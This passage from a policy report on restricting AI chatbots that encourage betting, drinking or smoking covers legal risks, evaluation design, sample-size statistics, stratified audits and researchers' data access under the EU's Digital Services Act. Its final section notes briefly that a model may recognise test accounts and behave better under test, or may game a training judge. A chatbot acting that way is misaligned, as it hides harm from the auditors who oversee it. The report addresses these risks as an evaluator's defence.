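The evidence about training seemed to favour a numerical limit on harmful replies as the main tool, but such a limit is legally riskier in the United States than in Europe. An American court could treat it as a content-based restriction on speech. A rule on the training reward itself, such as a ban on training chatbots for minors to maximise time spent, is easier to defend because it applies whatever the chatbot talks about, but outsiders find this kind of rule the hardest to check.

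An American state could combine the two by requiring companies to test for harm whenever they train on engagement, and making them liable if they ignore the results. Even a duty to publish those results might be challenged in court. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech and other categories of content. Confidential reports to a regulator, or a settlement in which the company agrees to an auditor, might be safer.

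In Europe, a regulator can use the AI Act's effects test now, and should start with the clearest cases, such as a chatbot that encourages users to bet after they have said they are in debt. The regulator would need staff who can run large tests, the power to order quick changes while a case is still open, and fines that apply from the first violation. Industry bodies could still advise companies before a launch, but the alcohol codes give little reason to let them decide who has broken the rules.

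## Measuring whether the restriction worked

A chatbot company can comply with a limit on harmful replies while its users gamble as much as before. To find out whether a rule also changed users' behaviour, a regulator has to plan the evaluation before the rule starts. Many researchers who studied advertising bans couldn't plan ahead in this way, and had to rely on sales figures and surveys collected for other purposes.

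### What to set up before the rule starts

The evaluator should record a baseline, ideally before the government announces the rule, because companies may change their products early. The baseline should cover several months so the evaluator can see whether harmful replies were already becoming rarer.

The effect of a restriction is easier to test for AI than for alcohol or tobacco, because a company can keep a copy of the model it used before the rule, whereas nobody can rerun 2017 in Lithuania. The evaluator can send identical messages to the old and new models and have the same judge score both sets of replies. The judge must not be updated between the two, because an update could change the results.

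The evaluator should publish the analysis plan before seeing any results, as the researchers studying Lithuania's alcohol marketing ban did. The plan should specify one main outcome and how large a change would count as success. Testing four unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives about a 19% chance of at least one. The evaluator should keep the exact test messages secret until the end, because a company could train its model on them.

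To get the best comparison group, the company can give the restricted version to randomly selected users in the weeks before the rule starts and leave the rest on the old version. Without a randomised group, the evaluator can compare the change with that in a country that doesn't have the rule. This fails if the company changes its model worldwide, because both countries then improve together and the rule appears to have had no effect.

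Chatbots not covered by the rule are a poor comparison group because users may move to them. Suppose harmful replies fall from 100,000 to 60,000 a month on the covered chatbots and rise from 100,000 to 120,000 on the others (invented figures). Difference-in-differences adds the 20,000 rise to the 40,000 fall and gives a reduction of 60,000, but the total fell by only 20,000.

The evaluator should track four outcomes separately:

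| Outcome | What to count | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Share of replies that encourage smoking, heavy drinking or risky betting | Tests of the model, samples of real conversations |
| Exposure | Number of harmful replies that people receive | Company logs |
| Behaviour | Cigarettes, drinks and bets | Surveys, sales figures, betting records |
| Movement | Use of services outside the rule, and their harmful replies | Surveys, tests of those services |

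A company can lower its rate of harmful replies without reducing people's exposure to them. If the rate halves while traffic doubles, people receive as many harmful replies as before.

### When harmful replies fall and betting doesn't

The earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million betting conversations a month shows how this can happen. It encouraged a bet in 1% of them, or 100,000, and caused 2,000 extra bets. Suppose 50,000 of the encouraging replies were blunt ("go on, bet the lot") and users ignored them, while the other 50,000 were gentle and each raised the chance of a bet by 4 percentage points. The gentle replies would then have caused all 2,000 extra bets.

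Now a rule leads the company to remove every blunt reply. Harmful output and exposure both fall by half, but the chatbot still causes 2,000 extra bets.

Measuring behaviour directly would reveal this, but it needs careful design because the effect may be small. Suppose users would go on to bet after 20% of these conversations without the chatbot's encouragement, and after 20.02% with it. Even if the rule removed every harmful reply, an evaluator comparing all conversations would need about 63 million in each group to detect the change reliably.

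A company could make the task much easier during a randomised trial by running the old model in the background on the same messages in both groups, to identify the 1% of conversations in which it would encourage a bet. Within that 1%, the old version would raise the chance of a bet from 20% to 22%, and the evaluator would need only about 6,500 conversations in each group, found by screening about 650,000 in each. The evaluator would still have to learn who placed a bet afterwards, for example by asking users to share their betting records.

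### How many replies to test

Harmful output is easier to measure, but the samples still have to be large. Let *p*₁ be the harmful share before the rule and *p*₂ the share afterwards. The number of outputs needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a change when there is none. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real.

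Reliably detecting the difference between the rates El and Zou reported, 1.60% and 1.86%, would take about 39,500 outputs in each group (7.85 × 0.0340 / 0.00000676). With the 1,024 they had, the same test could reliably detect only a rise from 1.60% to about 3.6%.

A rule that works well is easier to evaluate, because the required sample size falls quickly as the change gets larger. The table also covers a judge that misses 4 in 10 harmful outputs, and one that also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

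| True change in the harmful share | Perfect judge | Misses 4 in 10 | Misses 4 in 10 and wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60% to 1.86% | 39,500 | 66,300 | 132,000 |
| 1.60% to 1.20% | 13,500 | 22,700 | 50,500 |
| 1.60% to 0.80% | 2,900 | 4,900 | 11,800 |

To get these figures, replace each true share *p* in the formula with the share that the judge flags:

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

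Here *s* is the proportion of harmful outputs the judge catches, and *f* is the proportion of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. Because nearly all outputs are harmless, even a small *f* produces many false alarms. When 1.60% of outputs are harmful, a judge with *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01 flags slightly more harmless outputs than harmful ones. El and Zou's judge made no false alarms on ten safe posts, but a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would pass that check 90% of the time.

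A larger sample can make up for a judge whose error rate stays constant, but not for one whose error rate changes. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful both before and after the rule. If the judge catches 60% of them before the rule but only 40% after it, because the model has learned subtler wording, the flagged share falls from 1.2% to 0.8%. The rule then appears to have cut harm by a third, even though the share of harmful replies is unchanged. People therefore need to label samples from both periods, including replies that the judge passed as safe.

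The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten conversations with one user tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than ten conversations with different users. If each user supplies *m* conversations and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.05, the 39,500 rises to about 57,000. Running the judge again on the same outputs doesn't help. El and Zou's judge gave the untrained Llama model's posts the same unsafe rate, 0.98%, three times. That suggests the judge was consistent on those posts, but a new batch could still have had a different rate.

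### An audit that finds rare victims

Random samples work badly when the harm falls on a few people. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users are vulnerable and receive harmful replies in 30% of their conversations, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, a random sample of 1,000 conversations includes about 20 with vulnerable users. It should contain about 7 harmful replies:

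20 × 0.30 + 980 × 0.001 ≈ 7

An auditor who instead runs 500 tests with vulnerable profiles should find about 150. The margin of error on the rate for vulnerable users would be about 4 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the random sample.

The difference matters even more for detecting an improvement. Suppose the rule halves the rate for vulnerable users, from 30% to 15%. The auditor would need about 120 tests with vulnerable profiles before the rule and 120 after. With random samples, the overall rate would fall from about 0.70% to 0.40%, and the auditor would need about 9,500 conversations each time to detect the change.

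The auditor also needs tests with ordinary profiles, both for comparison and to estimate the overall rate. This approach, called stratified sampling, requires weighting each group by its real share of conversations:

overall rate = 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.70%

Without the weights, an audit with 500 tests of each kind would give a rate of about 15%, which is far too high for the whole service. The weights are also uncertain. If vulnerable users account for 4% of conversations instead of 2%, the overall rate rises to about 1.3%. An auditor should therefore report the rate for each group first, and the overall rate only with a range.

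### What outsiders need to see

Outside evaluators need a dated record of model versions and which users received each one. Otherwise they can't tell whether a change came from the rule or from an unrelated update. They also need continued access to the old versions.

A description of the training reward should list each signal, its scale and weight, and the judge that scores harm. Results from the company's own A/B tests would also be useful. Samples of conversation logs, with personal details removed, show what real users asked and received. An advertisement library, a searchable record of who paid for which advertisements, helps separate paid promotion from the model's own recommendations.

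Researchers have been losing access to this sort of data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether Meta's new protections for teenagers work. She was the lead author for a British taskforce that found significant barriers to research on online harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

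### What researchers can get in 2026

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers their strongest legal right to data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data. For restricted data, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers". Ireland's regulator decides most of these cases because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

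Researchers' access to public platform data is uneven. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* reports that the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for failing to give researchers public data and partly for an inadequate advertisement library. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*, the Commission also says in its decision that platforms can't refuse people access just because they aren't affiliated with a university or other institution.

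Restricted data is much harder to get. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026. The request failed five of seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The team even failed to prove that its members were university researchers, because its documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

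By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications for vetted researchers' access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September they had still approved none, according to media researcher Axel Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, a specialist in this kind of data, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. But twelve days earlier Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. The accounts conflict, but both are compatible with very few researchers having any restricted data.

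Even a successful applicant for platform data has to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns describes these as superficial. Researchers have also asked for the platforms' A/B test data, which anyone evaluating engagement rewards would need.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It will then have to assess ChatGPT's risks, give researchers access to data and publish an advertisement library.

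It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation is based on its search feature, which many conversations never use. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, researchers may get data on search answers but not on the private conversations in which a user asks whether to have another drink. Access to public data won't help much with those conversations either, and the advertisement library won't include unpaid recommendations.

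The public can already read the risk assessments and outside audits of the other designated services. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of them. These reports are useful for finding out what a company says it measures, but they don't replace the underlying data.

Article 40 applies only to designated services, so it will usually not cover a small companion app or a bookmaker's own assistant. Users may move to these services after a restriction. An evaluator who relies on Article 40 could wait four months and then be refused. A new rule on AI promotion should therefore include its own right to data, cover small services, and require companies to save baseline records.

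### How test accounts and simulated users mislead

Without logs, evaluators must rely on simulated users or on test accounts they run themselves. Both are useful for measuring harmful output, but each can fail in several ways.

| What goes wrong | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|
| The company or its model recognises the tests | Test accounts get far fewer harmful replies than similar real conversations |
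| New accounts lack the memory that real users build up | The harmful share changes as the accounts age |
| All the test accounts receive one experimental version | Accounts opened at other times or places give different results |
| Test messages are blunter than real ones | The model refuses more often than it does in the logs |
| Simulated users are too alike | Scores for the trait under study hardly vary |
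| Simulated users don't match the population | Reweighting them to match real users changes the result |
| The simulator favours its own writing style | A simulator from another company gives a different answer |

Eshuijs and colleagues scored their simulated users on how strongly they sought approval or how fixed their political views were, but the scores varied too little to compare vulnerable users with others. To create a contrast, they had a language model rewrite some of the messages. That is sensible in an experiment about causes, but an audit built this way would reveal little about how often real users write such messages. Auditors should, like them, score harm with a different model from the one that supplied the training ratings. Otherwise a chatbot could do well just by producing responses that the training model rates highly.

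A simulated audience can differ from a real population. For their demographic audience, El and Zou drew each person's attributes at random from uniform distributions, so a 16-year-old with a high level of education and a high income was as likely as one with low levels of both. They also acknowledge that a language model simulating an audience may favour text that resembles its own style. It might then choose a post that real people would ignore.

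Several of the signs in the table can be seen only by comparing the tests with real conversations. If a company won't release its logs, volunteers can donate their chat histories. These can show whether the test messages are realistic, but not how common harm is in general, because volunteers may be more careful or less embarrassed than other users. Unlike a simulated user, a volunteer can also share a betting record, which lets the evaluator check whether a bet followed the chatbot's advice.
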